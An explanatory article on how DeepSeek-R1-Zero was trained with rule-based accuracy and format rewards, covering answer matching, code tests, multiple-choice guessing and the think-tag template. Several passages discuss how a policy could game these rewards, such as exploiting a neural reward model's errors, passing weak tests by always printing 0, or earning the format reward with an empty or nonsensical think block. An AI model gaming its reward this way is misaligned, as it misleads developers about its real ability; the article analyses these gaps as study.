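# Rule-Based Accuracy and Format Rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

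## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero is and how it was trained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero (R1-Zero) is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a preprint, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company wanted to know how far a model could get at mathematics, programming and similar problems through reinforcement learning alone, which is training by trial and error against a score. Fixed programs computed the score using rules for two rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for following the required layout. Nobody graded the outputs by hand or wrote solutions for the model to imitate.

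DeepSeek made the better-known DeepSeek-R1 later, by alternating supervised training on curated examples with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is the simpler experiment, but R1's answers are easier to read and it is more useful as an assistant.

### The base model

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a neural network over a huge amount of text and adjusting it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly produced George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. It knew the answer but had not been trained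 to answer a question and stop.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, this text came from ordinary web pages and e-books and included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it added no such material on purpose. The base model had therefore been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which matters for any estimate of what the later training added.

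### One question through the loop

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat has a policy, which is a rule for switching the heater on or off at a given temperature. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings. Training then strengthens the switching that led to reward, until the policy is sensible.

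For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The situation it faces is a question, and its action is a complete output, which researchers call a rollout. Unlike the thermostat, the model starts out pretrained and capable rather than random, its answer to one question doesn't affect which question comes next, and it receives one reward for the whole output, even if that output is thousands of tokens long.

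DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement includes a competition problem as a sample of the data for R1. The problem is to find the one positive whole number n for which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number. With some work the sum reduces to √(n⁴ + 289), and the answer is 12, because √(20,736 + 289) is exactly 145. A program can check an output using only the final answer, 12.

The loop begins with the policy sampling 16 rollouts for the question. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four rollouts give 12 as the answer and another makes an algebra mistake. Another factors 289 as 17 × 17 instead of 1 × 289 and gets n = 0, which is not positive. A few reach the length limit without giving an answer.

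Two programs then score each response. One, an answer matcher, gives 1 if the final answer matches the stored 12 and 0 otherwise. The other checks the format of the response. Neither evaluates the algebra leading to the answer.

An algorithm called GRPO then compares each rollout's score with those of the other 15 and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the four successful rollouts more probable and the tokens in the rest less probable. If the same question came up again, perhaps five rollouts in 16 would end with the answer 12. Each update changes the model only slightly, so the method depends on thousands of updates.

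Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* article, pointed out two consequences of this arrangement in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* (2025). If every attempt at a question fails, the model learns nothing from it, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. Since the reward covers the whole output, every token in a successful rollout gets credit, including those in dead ends. Kambhampati thinks it odd to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the model has learned something about process. His objection is fair as far as the training signal goes, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the argument for it is good or bad.

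In DeepSeek's system, separate software modules ran these stages. A rollout module spread the questions over many copies of the model. A rule-based reward module contained the answer matcher, the format checker and a program that executes code, and a training module computed the parameter changes. The rule-based checks needed no GPU memory, but they were slow, so DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by running them while other stages were working.

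### What DeepSeek left out

The usual route from base model to assistant is longer. Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect questions with good answers and train the base model to reproduce those answers token by token. They then ask people to compare pairs of outputs, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, using the reward model to compute the score. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

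R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning. It also used no neural reward model, mainly because DeepSeek feared that the policy would learn to exploit such a model's errors. Training on automatically checked answers is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and colleagues coined for their Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024. They applied the method to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas DeepSeek applied it directly to the base model.

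By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero was trained from V3 Base without supervised fine-tuning, a step that helped turn the same base model into the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Press coverage can mislead on this point, as Science News reported that DeepSeek had also trained V3 Base in the traditional supervised manner. People did contribute to R1-Zero in other ways. They had written most of the pretraining text, the problems came with reference answers or tests, and DeepSeek's staff wrote the fixed prompt used to have the model give its reasoning before its answer.

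DeepSeek left out the fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human examples would limit exploration. When people write example solutions, they tend to present the finished argument and omit the checking and backtracking that produced it. A model trained to copy these solutions may do the same, which leaves reinforcement learning with less variety to select from. Without the examples, the company argued, the model could find ways of solving problems that nobody had thought to demonstrate.

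The hypothesis is plausible, but DeepSeek's results do not settle it. On the way to R1, the company fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand curated examples and then applied rule-based reinforcement learning. This intermediate model scored lower than R1-Zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest (74.0% against 77.9%), which fits the hypothesis, but higher on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems (63.5% against 50.0%). The two runs also differed in other respects, including an extra reward for keeping to one language, so neither gap can be attributed to the human examples alone. In its January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek reported that starting data designed "with human priors" led to better performance than R1-Zero's.

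### The size of the run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, which makes 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over the whole run. DeepSeek initially limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens (very roughly 25,000 English words), then doubled the limit to 65,536 at step 8,200, about four-fifths of the way through training.

The extra room was useful because the outputs had been growing. The preprint shows the average response lengthening steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens into the thousands, though no rule rewarded length. DeepSeek calls this growth in "thinking time" intrinsic to the model. Put more plainly, longer outputs with more checking reached the right answer more often, so the training updates made them more probable.

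Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The $294,000 figure reported in the press, for instance in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), covers both R1-Zero and R1 but excludes the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model. Lambert calculates that all the training that led to R1 used about 5% as much computing time as pretraining. That share was small even by the standards of the following year, when single reinforcement learning experiments could use 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours.

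### The AIME scores

The result that drew most attention was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. These scores are pass@1, which here means accuracy averaged over many sampled attempts at each problem. On a set of 30 problems, the model went from between four and five correct answers on average to about 23.

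DeepSeek also tracked the model's accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five difficulty levels. Accuracy improved most on the harder problems. It soon reached 90 to 95% on the easiest three levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the training run.

This was a strong result for its time. In the preprint's tables, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no comparable training in reasoning, scored 9.3% on the same contest, and an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 74.4%. These scores are now dated. DeepSeek itself had moved on to V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale by December 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release as technical papers show frontier innovation* (2026).

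Another reason for caution about the absolute numbers is that the base model's pretraining text ran to July 2024, some months after the contest, so it could have included web pages with the contest's problems and solutions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it concedes that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. Any such contamination would have been in the model from the start of reinforcement learning, so it cannot by itself account for the whole climb from 15.6%, though it could have made the climb easier.

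### Three versions of the paper

The paper exists in several versions, which give two different AIME scores for R1-Zero. The January 2025 preprint reports a final score of 71.0%, or 86.7% when the model answers each problem 64 times and the most common answer counts. It also gives little detail about the training, mentioning "thousands of RL steps" but not the number of questions or rollouts per step.

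The *Nature* article followed in September 2025, after peer review, and reported 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1, figures that Nature Asia repeated in its press summary. According to Scientific American, the referees' comments led DeepSeek to add technical detail, including the kinds of data it had trained on, and to tone down language that made the model sound human. The preprint had highlighted an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted a derivation with "Wait, wait" and started again, and had called it an aha moment for the researchers as well. In the supplement, however, DeepSeek warns that R1's lively first-person reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and is no sign of human-like intelligence. The supplement also breaks down the reasoning questions by type, with 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

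It is less clear why the AIME score rose by seven points between the two versions. A natural explanation would be that the newer score comes from a later checkpoint, saved after the length limit was increased. R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%. But its scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench and its rating on the programming site Codeforces are identical in both versions, which is hard to explain if the checkpoint changed, unless DeepSeek repeated only some of the tests.

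DeepSeek revised the preprint in January 2026. The Star's coverage focused mainly on the new description of what each of the 18 core contributors had done. The revision is convenient for readers interested in the training because it combines the main text and most of the supplementary detail in one document. It still reports the score of 77.9%.

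## The accuracy reward: how answers and code were checked

The accuracy reward gives a rollout 1 if its final answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unscored. *DeepSeek-R1*, in its revised preprint, explains that the reward depends only on whether the final prediction is correct and does not constrain how the model reaches it.

Clear explanations earned no reward either, and R1-Zero did not learn to write them. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the summary R1-Zero gave after its reasoning contained only the final answer. When DeepSeek later turned some of these outputs into training examples for R1, it used its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write readable solutions.

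DeepSeek states the 1-or-0 rule for mathematics and calls the science reward binary. For code, it says a program should pass every test but doesn't specify the score for one that passes only some. The natural reading is zero, and other researchers have read it that way. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained open code models in the style of R1 with a reward of 1 if all tests passed and 0 otherwise, which they describe as similar to DeepSeek's.

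### The training questions

DeepSeek sorts its reasoning questions, which are all in Chinese or English, into four types. The table below splits the code questions into two groups because contest problems and bug fixes come with different kinds of tests.

| Type | Questions | What the model must produce | What earns the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | A match with the reference answer |
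| Contest programming | 17,000 | A complete function or program | Passing all the hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Corrected source code | Passing all the unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The letter of an option | The correct letter |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | A match with the stored answer |

The mathematics questions come from exams and competitions and range in difficulty from regional contests to international olympiads. They average 122 tokens. DeepSeek says it took them only from competitions held before 2023, which rules out the AIME 2024 problems used for R1-Zero's best-known score. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

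The supplement gives inconsistent figures for code. Its text counts 17,000 contest problems "along with" 8,000 bug fixes, but its summary table gives 17,000 for both together. The overall total is therefore either 80,000 or 88,000 questions. R1-Zero's results weakly suggest that bug fixing played a small part. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, it solved 43.2%, barely more than DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%, although it was far ahead of V3 in mathematics. DeepSeek says it had very little reinforcement learning data for engineering tasks when it trained R1.

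### From a mathematics output to a score

A whole number such as 12 is easy to check, but many training questions have answers that can be written in several ways, and checking these takes a more sophisticated program. One example is finding the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. R1-Zero was working on this question when it wrote "Wait, wait" in the "aha moment" that *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces.

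There is only one real solution, so the sum is that solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. As a check, when a = 3 the formula gives 1, and √(3 − √(3 + 1)) is also 1.

DeepSeek has not published its matching program, but open-source equivalents show how one works. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of projects that tried to reproduce R1, found that many used Math-Verify, a grader from Hugging Face. Math-Verify extracts the answer, converts it to a common form, and compares it with the reference answer, according to a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

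The grader first has to extract the final answer, because a rollout can run to thousands of tokens and contain dozens of formulas. DeepSeek required the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, which is a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. The grader then searches for the answer with text patterns. Math-Verify tries the most specific patterns first, and if a pattern matches in several places, it starts with the last match. So if the model boxes one answer, finds a mistake and boxes another, the second answer counts.

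Next, a grader normalises the answer by removing differences that don't affect the mathematics. It typically deletes spaces and dollar signs, drops the commas from 1,000,000 and treats two LaTeX commands for a fraction as the same. It then converts the cleaned text into an object that an algebra program can work with. Math-Verify uses SymPy, a Python algebra library, for this.

To compare the two answers, the grader can subtract one from the other and use SymPy to simplify the difference. If it simplifies to zero, the answers are equal. Simplification can be slow or fail, so graders often set a time limit, and some also substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results.

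Suppose five rollouts for the question above end differently. The table shows how each would score if the grader compared answers as text and if it compared them as algebra.

| End of the rollout | Compared as text | Compared as algebra |
|---|---|---|
| (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/2 + √(a − 3/4) | 0 | 1 |
| (2a − 2)/(1 + √(4a − 3)) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer before the length limit | 0 | 0 |

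The first three answers are equivalent, and all equal 1 when a is 3. The fourth comes from the common mistake of adding up all the roots after squaring the equation twice. The resulting fourth-degree equation has four real roots that sum to 0, but three of them do not solve the original equation.

The software installed on a machine can determine whether the second and third rollouts earn a reward. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training neural networks, includes a reward for competition mathematics. It compares answers as algebra if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares the text after stripping the surrounding spaces. The same training script could therefore reward different rollouts on two computers, so describing a reward as "rule-based" does not fully specify it unless the rules are public.

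Equations need another rule. DeepSeek gives y = 2x + 1 as an example of an answer, and a model might write the same line as 4x − 2y + 2 = 0. A grader has to move everything to one side in both equations and then test whether one side is a constant multiple of the other, because subtracting one formula from the other doesn't show whether the equations are equivalent. Here, 4x − 2y + 2 is −2 times y − 2x − 1.

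A grader needs a tolerance for decimal answers, and some graders also accept 50 for 50%. Each of these choices changes the reward for a few rollouts from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Some developers avoid the problem by restricting the answers. Zhang and colleagues report that ByteDance researchers rewrote about 17,000 competition questions for the DAPO project so that every answer was a whole number, which makes matching almost trivial. DeepSeek accepted expressions and equations, which allowed a wider range of questions but made the reward depend more on the quality of its matching program.

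When DeepSeek tested finished models on AIME and MATH, it read the answer from the box, rounded numbers "as needed" and parsed expressions with SymPy. It also used SymPy to pick out correct R1-Zero outputs when it prepared examples for R1. The training reward probably worked in much the same way, since maintaining two separate matchers would be odd, but DeepSeek does not say so in the supplement.

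A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores 0 under the stated rule, however good its reasoning was. This may partly explain why R1-Zero's performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit. The average response length jumped at the same point. Some rollouts that the old limit would have cut off could now finish and receive a reward, but the longer limit also let the model attempt longer solutions.

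### Multiple-choice science and logic puzzles

The 22,000 science questions are much simpler to grade. Each has four to eight options, and the program checks whether the model chose the right letter. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the set, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%, with the rest on health, medicine and other subjects.

A model can pass this check and earn the reward by guessing, even without any knowledge of the subject. With four options, random guessing would produce four correct rollouts out of 16 on average, and the chance of at least one correct rollout is 99%. With eight options, the average falls to two and the chance to 88%.

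Lucky rollouts do limited harm over a long run. A blind guess is equally likely to be right whatever reasoning precedes it, so rewarding lucky guesses adds noise to training but doesn't favour any particular way of reasoning. Even so, several other teams excluded multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the company StepFun filtered them out as unverifiable for its replication, Open-Reasoner-Zero. The Big-Math dataset team also removed them, and converted 47,000 multiple-choice problems into questions with open answers.

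DeepSeek does not explain why it kept the multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is that they let a rule check answers in subjects like biology and chemistry, where a free-form answer could be a sentence, a name with several synonyms or a structural formula. No simple program can match all of those to a reference answer. The drawback is a weaker check for about a quarter of the training questions.

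Some of the 15,000 logic questions are brain-teasers, classic puzzles and knowledge questions from the web, which DeepSeek uses in multiple-choice form. Programs generated the rest, including ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and "zebra" puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Logic questions are longer than the others, at about 420 tokens on average, because they include clues and rules.

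Another group of logic questions comes from programming problems and their test cases. Each test case pairs an input with its correct output, so it can be turned into a reasoning question, such as what output a given input should produce. The model has to reason through the procedure instead of writing a program, and the answer matcher can check the result without running any code.

One of DeepSeek's examples, the 24 game, is hard to check by matching a stored answer. A player combines four given numbers to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, but many sets of numbers have several solutions. A fair check therefore has to calculate the value of the model's expression and confirm that it uses the right numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe this check in TinyZero and Mini-R1, two small replications that trained on a similar game called Countdown. DeepSeek lists only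 options and numbers as outputs for its logic questions, so it may have reworded the puzzle or used a special check that it didn't describe.

### From a program to a score

Code usually has no single reference answer to match, since two correct programs may have no line in common, so the check has to run the program. The prompt DeepSeek used to generate tests, included in its supplement, contains a contest problem that shows what such a check measures.

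The input is a word and a whole number k. The program must count the "complete" substrings of the word, where a substring is any unbroken run of its letters. A substring is complete if each letter in it occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. In the problem statement's two examples, the answer is 3 for "igigee" with k = 2, because "ee", "igig" and the whole word qualify, and 6 for "aaabbbccc" with k = 3.

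In outline, the checker extracts the program from the end of a rollout, runs it on each hidden input in turn, and compares what it prints with the expected output. It also stops any program that takes too long.

The first program counts letters correctly but does not apply the rule about neighbours. It still gets both examples right, because neither contains a substring that only that rule would exclude. A hidden test with the word "aadd" and k = 2 exposes the mistake. The correct answer is 2, but the program prints 3 because it also counts the whole word, even though a and d are three places apart in the alphabet. Its reward is 0. If the checker used only the examples in the problem statement, the reward would be 1, and training would make the mistake more common.

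The second program applies both rules correctly, but it checks every substring. The problem allows words of up to 100,000 letters, and a word of that length has about five billion substrings. The program therefore exceeds any reasonable time limit, and its reward is also 0.

The third program uses the fact that a complete substring with m different letters must be exactly m × k letters long. There are only 26 letters, so it tries at most 26 lengths. It slides a window of each length along the word, which takes at most about 2.6 million moves, and finishes quickly. It passes every test and receives a reward of 1.

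DeepSeek says its hidden tests for code assess performance as well as correctness, which in contest problems means finding an efficient method. The mathematics reward is less strict, since a clumsy solution earns it in full if it reaches the right answer within the length limit.

The bug-fixing questions are checked on the same principle. DeepSeek took them from real issues on GitHub, a site where many developers share and maintain software. The model receives a description of the problem and the faulty code. Each question comes with unit tests, small programs that check individual parts of the software. The corrected code must pass all of these tests, at least some of which the faulty version fails.

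A bug fix can also be rewarded without running tests. Zhang and colleagues describe SWE-RL, a project that rewarded the model according to how closely its corrected code resembled the code human developers had written. This avoids having to set up each piece of software to run, and it gives credit for coming close. But a fix that differs from the developers' version can be just as good, and a difference of a single character can crash the program. Unit tests are a better measure of whether the software works, provided they cover the fault.

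### Where the tests come from

Rewarding code accurately requires good tests, which are hard to get. Programming sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder publish their problems but, according to DeepSeek, not their full sets of test cases. The supplement describes how DeepSeek built its own test cases for 5,151 Codeforces problems and 2,504 AtCoder problems.

DeepSeek first asked DeepSeek-V2.5, one of its earlier models, to write short Python programs that generate inputs. The prompt includes a worked example based on the substring problem. One generator in the example produces ten random words of 10,000 letters each, which together reach the size limit. Others produce a single very long word, a word that repeats one letter, and a word that alternates between two letters. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked for inputs that are "adversarial" and large enough to make incorrect programs exceed the time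 limit.

Variety matters because random inputs can be weak tests. In the generator for ten random words, k is a random number between 1 and the length of the word. Most values of k are so large that no substring could be complete, so the correct answer is almost always 0. A program that always prints 0 would pass nearly all of these tests. It would fail on the word made of one repeated letter, which always contains at least one complete substring.

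After generating the inputs, DeepSeek filtered the tests in two phases. It first ran contestants' submissions that were known to be correct. DeepSeek discarded any test that a correct program failed, because the failure meant the test was faulty, perhaps with an input that broke the problem's rules. The correct programs presumably also supplied the expected outputs, since the generators produce only inputs, but DeepSeek does not say so.

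In the second phase, it used submissions known to be wrong and kept sets of tests that exposed their flaws, so that the final tests separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. For the substring problem, a submission like the program that ignores the neighbour rule would show whether the tests were thorough enough.

Zeng and colleagues used a cheaper method for their open dataset. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 programming questions and generate about 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solve each question and threw out every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

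DeepSeek's filter has a sounder basis because it used real programs whose correctness was already known, whereas Zeng and colleagues relied on one model's solution. If that solution is wrong, the filter throws out good tests and may keep bad ones that agree with the mistake. However, DeepSeek's tests were chosen for catching contestants' errors, so they may miss errors that only a model would make.

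Even the cheaper tests were good enough to train on. Zeng and colleagues used them to train a seven-billion-parameter base model directly, and its score on HumanEval-plus, a benchmark of short Python problems, improved by over 25% in only 80 training steps.

R1-Zero may not have trained on any of DeepSeek's filtered tests. DeepSeek describes these tests in its account of the "cold-start" data, the few thousand curated examples with which it began training R1. It collected those examples after training R1-Zero, which generated many of them. The 7,655 problems are also fewer than half of the 17,000 contest problems in the reinforcement learning data. DeepSeek may have prepared tests for the rest in the same way or used public collections that already included them.

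### Partial credit

Weak tests also matter when deciding whether to give a program partial credit for passing only some tests. If each program's reward were the share of tests it passed, training could still favour the better attempts at a hard problem even when all 16 programs fail at least one test.

The share of tests a program passes can be a poor measure of its quality. With the random words described above, a program that always prints 0 could get most of the reward without solving the task. Zeng and colleagues noticed a milder version of this problem when they used pass rates to pick better and worse programs for training a separate reward model. They argue that a small difference in pass rate does not necessarily mean that one program is more accurate, so they counted a program as better only if it passed more than 80% of the tests and its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points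 above the other's. For reinforcement learning with tests alone, they went back to rewarding a program only if it passed every test.

Other teams have used partial credit where the parts of an answer are easier to separate. Zhang and colleagues describe Sudoku rewards that depend on the share of empty cells the model fills in correctly, with a large bonus for a complete solution. Partial credit is meaningful here because each cell has one right digit. For contest programs, the stricter rule seems safer, as long as the base model fully solves enough problems for training to get started.

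### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

DeepSeek has released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, code for running them, and usage guidelines with a data sample. It has not released the training questions, the tests or the reward code. The *Nature* supplement gives the types and numbers of questions, which were unavailable when Zhang and colleagues wrote their survey, but leaves out most of what an engineer would need to rebuild the checks.

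DeepSeek does not say how the training program extracted and normalised answers to mathematics problems, how much rounding it allowed, or where the reference answers came from. For code, DeepSeek does not give the number of tests per problem, the time and memory limits, or the accepted programming languages. The time limit alone could change many scores, since a method that is fast enough in C++ may be too slow in Python.

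*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, presents a published commentary that criticizes the study for not being transparent about its training data and for being hard to reproduce. The criticism is justified for the accuracy checks, because nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun them or measure how often they were wrong.

However, the missing details probably do not include anything essential to DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek repeated its R1-Zero recipe on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, two open projects that started from the same model but used their own data and graders, reached 48.1% and 50.0%. The comparison shows that published tools were good enough to match DeepSeek's result at this size, but it does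 not isolate the effect of the checks because the projects also used different training algorithms.

The reported numbers of questions also don't match. *DeepSeek-R1* defines a training step as one update of the policy and gives 32 different questions per step, which makes 332,800 questions over 10,400 steps, counting repeats. DeepSeek says the run lasted 1.6 epochs (full passes through the training set). That implies a training set of 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only 80,000 or 88,000 reasoning questions.

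Including DeepSeek's other listed questions would not remove the discrepancy. DeepSeek also lists 66,000 general questions about helpfulness and 12,000 about harmlessness, but it used these for R1, and adding them all would bring the total to only 166,000. Counting each step as a larger batch would increase the discrepancy.

R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set of questions than the one in the supplement. DeepSeek describes that set as its reinforcement learning data in general, without tying it to the R1-Zero run, and the mixture varied between runs. For the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, for example, DeepSeek mentions mathematics, code and science questions but no logic. Alternatively, the figure of 1.6 epochs may be wrong, or DeepSeek may have counted epochs in an unusual way.

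The number of questions affects how often the model saw each one. If there were 208,000, it made about 26 attempts at each on average over the whole run. If there were 80,000 or 88,000, it made between 60 and 67, which would have given it more opportunity to memorise individual answers. Memorising training answers could inflate the reward during training, but it could not directly explain the higher score on AIME 2024, because those problems appeared after DeepSeek's cut-off for competition questions.

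## The format reward and the think/answer template

R1-Zero's second reward, the format reward, gave credit for putting the reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags. It is easily confused with the template (the fixed prompt text containing the instruction to use the tags) and the boxed answer (a convention that helped the answer matcher find the final result).

The prompt template in *DeepSeek-R1* describes a conversation between a user with a problem and an assistant who reasons through it before replying. It specifies that the reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags, and shows this layout once. The training question comes next, followed by "Assistant:", which a base model would naturally continue with the assistant's reply.

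The format reward gives the model a reason to follow the template, which would not otherwise affect its score. After each rollout, a program looks for the tags. DeepSeek's definition of the reward mentions only the think tags, although the template asks for both pairs, and it does not list the possible scores. Researchers who copied the recipe have used 1 and 0. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives 1 if the response follows the template's layout and 0 otherwise. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same values to train a trillion-parameter model, and their check covers both pairs of tags.

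The requirement to box the final answer is part of the accuracy reward. A mathematics rollout with perfect tags but no box could lose the accuracy point because the matcher might not find the answer. DeepSeek's template doesn't mention a box, so the instruction presumably came with the question. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put it in the template for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, StepFun's replication. They told the model to write its answer inside answer tags and explained that a program would extract the final answer from a box.

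### Why DeepSeek constrained only the layout

DeepSeek deliberately kept the template short. According to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it avoided "mandating reflective reasoning or promoting particular problem-solving strategies" so that it could observe how the model developed naturally. If the prompt had told the model to check its work, any checking that appeared during training might have been just a result of following that instruction.

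The template includes an instruction to reason before answering, so it is not completely neutral. But it has no instruction to backtrack or make second attempts, so DeepSeek could reasonably say it had not requested these behaviors.

Those habits were at least partly present in the base model before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, on 500 MATH questions with the R1 template. It already produced outputs containing "Aha", "wait" and proposals to check the problem again. R1-Zero did this more often, but the researchers found that outputs with such self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

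DeepSeek says the tags also make the output easier to interpret and analyse because they clearly mark off the reasoning. When it trained R1 to be helpful, it used this separation to score only the final summary, so that the training would interfere less with the reasoning. However, the tags show only where the model put its reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound or the answer depends on it.

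### What the rule accepts

The competition problem from DeepSeek's data sample, whose answer is 12, can serve as a test case for the definition. The table uses two assumptions: each reward is 1 or 0, and the format check covers only the think tags. DeepSeek adds the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight.

The last column applies a different rule, from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025). In that study, the correct format earned 0.1, and a correct answer earned a further 1 only if the format was right.

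| Output | Accuracy | Format | DeepSeek's sum | Format required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in tags, then 12 in a box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning without tags, then 12 in a box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty think block, then 12 in a box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Nonsense in tags, then 12 in a box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Nonsense in tags, then 7 in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

DeepSeek's rule gives a correct solution without tags the same score as a correctly tagged response with nonsensical reasoning and a wrong answer. Making the format a precondition is harsher on the correct solution, which then scores 0 while the tagged response scores 0.1. DeepSeek's sum gives correct answers some credit early in training, when a base model often gets the layout wrong. The other study's small format score instead prevents a model from ever earning much from layout alone.

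A response with an empty think block and a correct answer gets full marks under the accuracy and format rules as written, because the format rule doesn't require the reasoning to have any content. DeepSeek doesn't say whether its checker rejected empty blocks.

The accuracy reward probably kept R1-Zero from leaving the think block empty, since longer reasoning led to more right answers. That incentive is weaker on easy questions and on multiple-choice questions, where an immediate guess among four options would still earn both the accuracy and format points a quarter of the time.

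Some researchers tried to close this gap by making the format check stricter. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles with a strict format reward that penalised outputs for taking shortcuts. They list it among the choices that made their training stable. A stricter check can reject an empty block, but checking tags and their order still cannot distinguish a sound argument from filler.

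### How the template changes a base model's answers

The template affects what the model can do before training starts, and the effect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues gave several base models the same 500 MATH questions without a template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. They then tried the R1 template and Alibaba's Qwen-Math template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

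DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, which led the researchers to call it a nearly pure base model. The R1 template made both it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answer more often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered every question without a template.

The researchers then measured the accuracy of two Qwen mathematics models on five benchmarks, including AIME 2024. The table shows the average scores in percent.

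| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model could do mathematics, since it averaged 38.2 when it saw only the question. The unfamiliar prompt kept it from using that ability, and it scored 0.0. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so that a bare question already looked like the start of a solution.

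Reinforcement learning later removed most of the difference. The researchers trained the smaller model with each of the three prompts, and all three could reach about 40% given suitable training questions. Measured from the scores in the table, the run with the R1 template gained roughly 32 points, while the run without a template gained about seven. Much of the larger gain was recovery, because the template had lowered the model's score before training.

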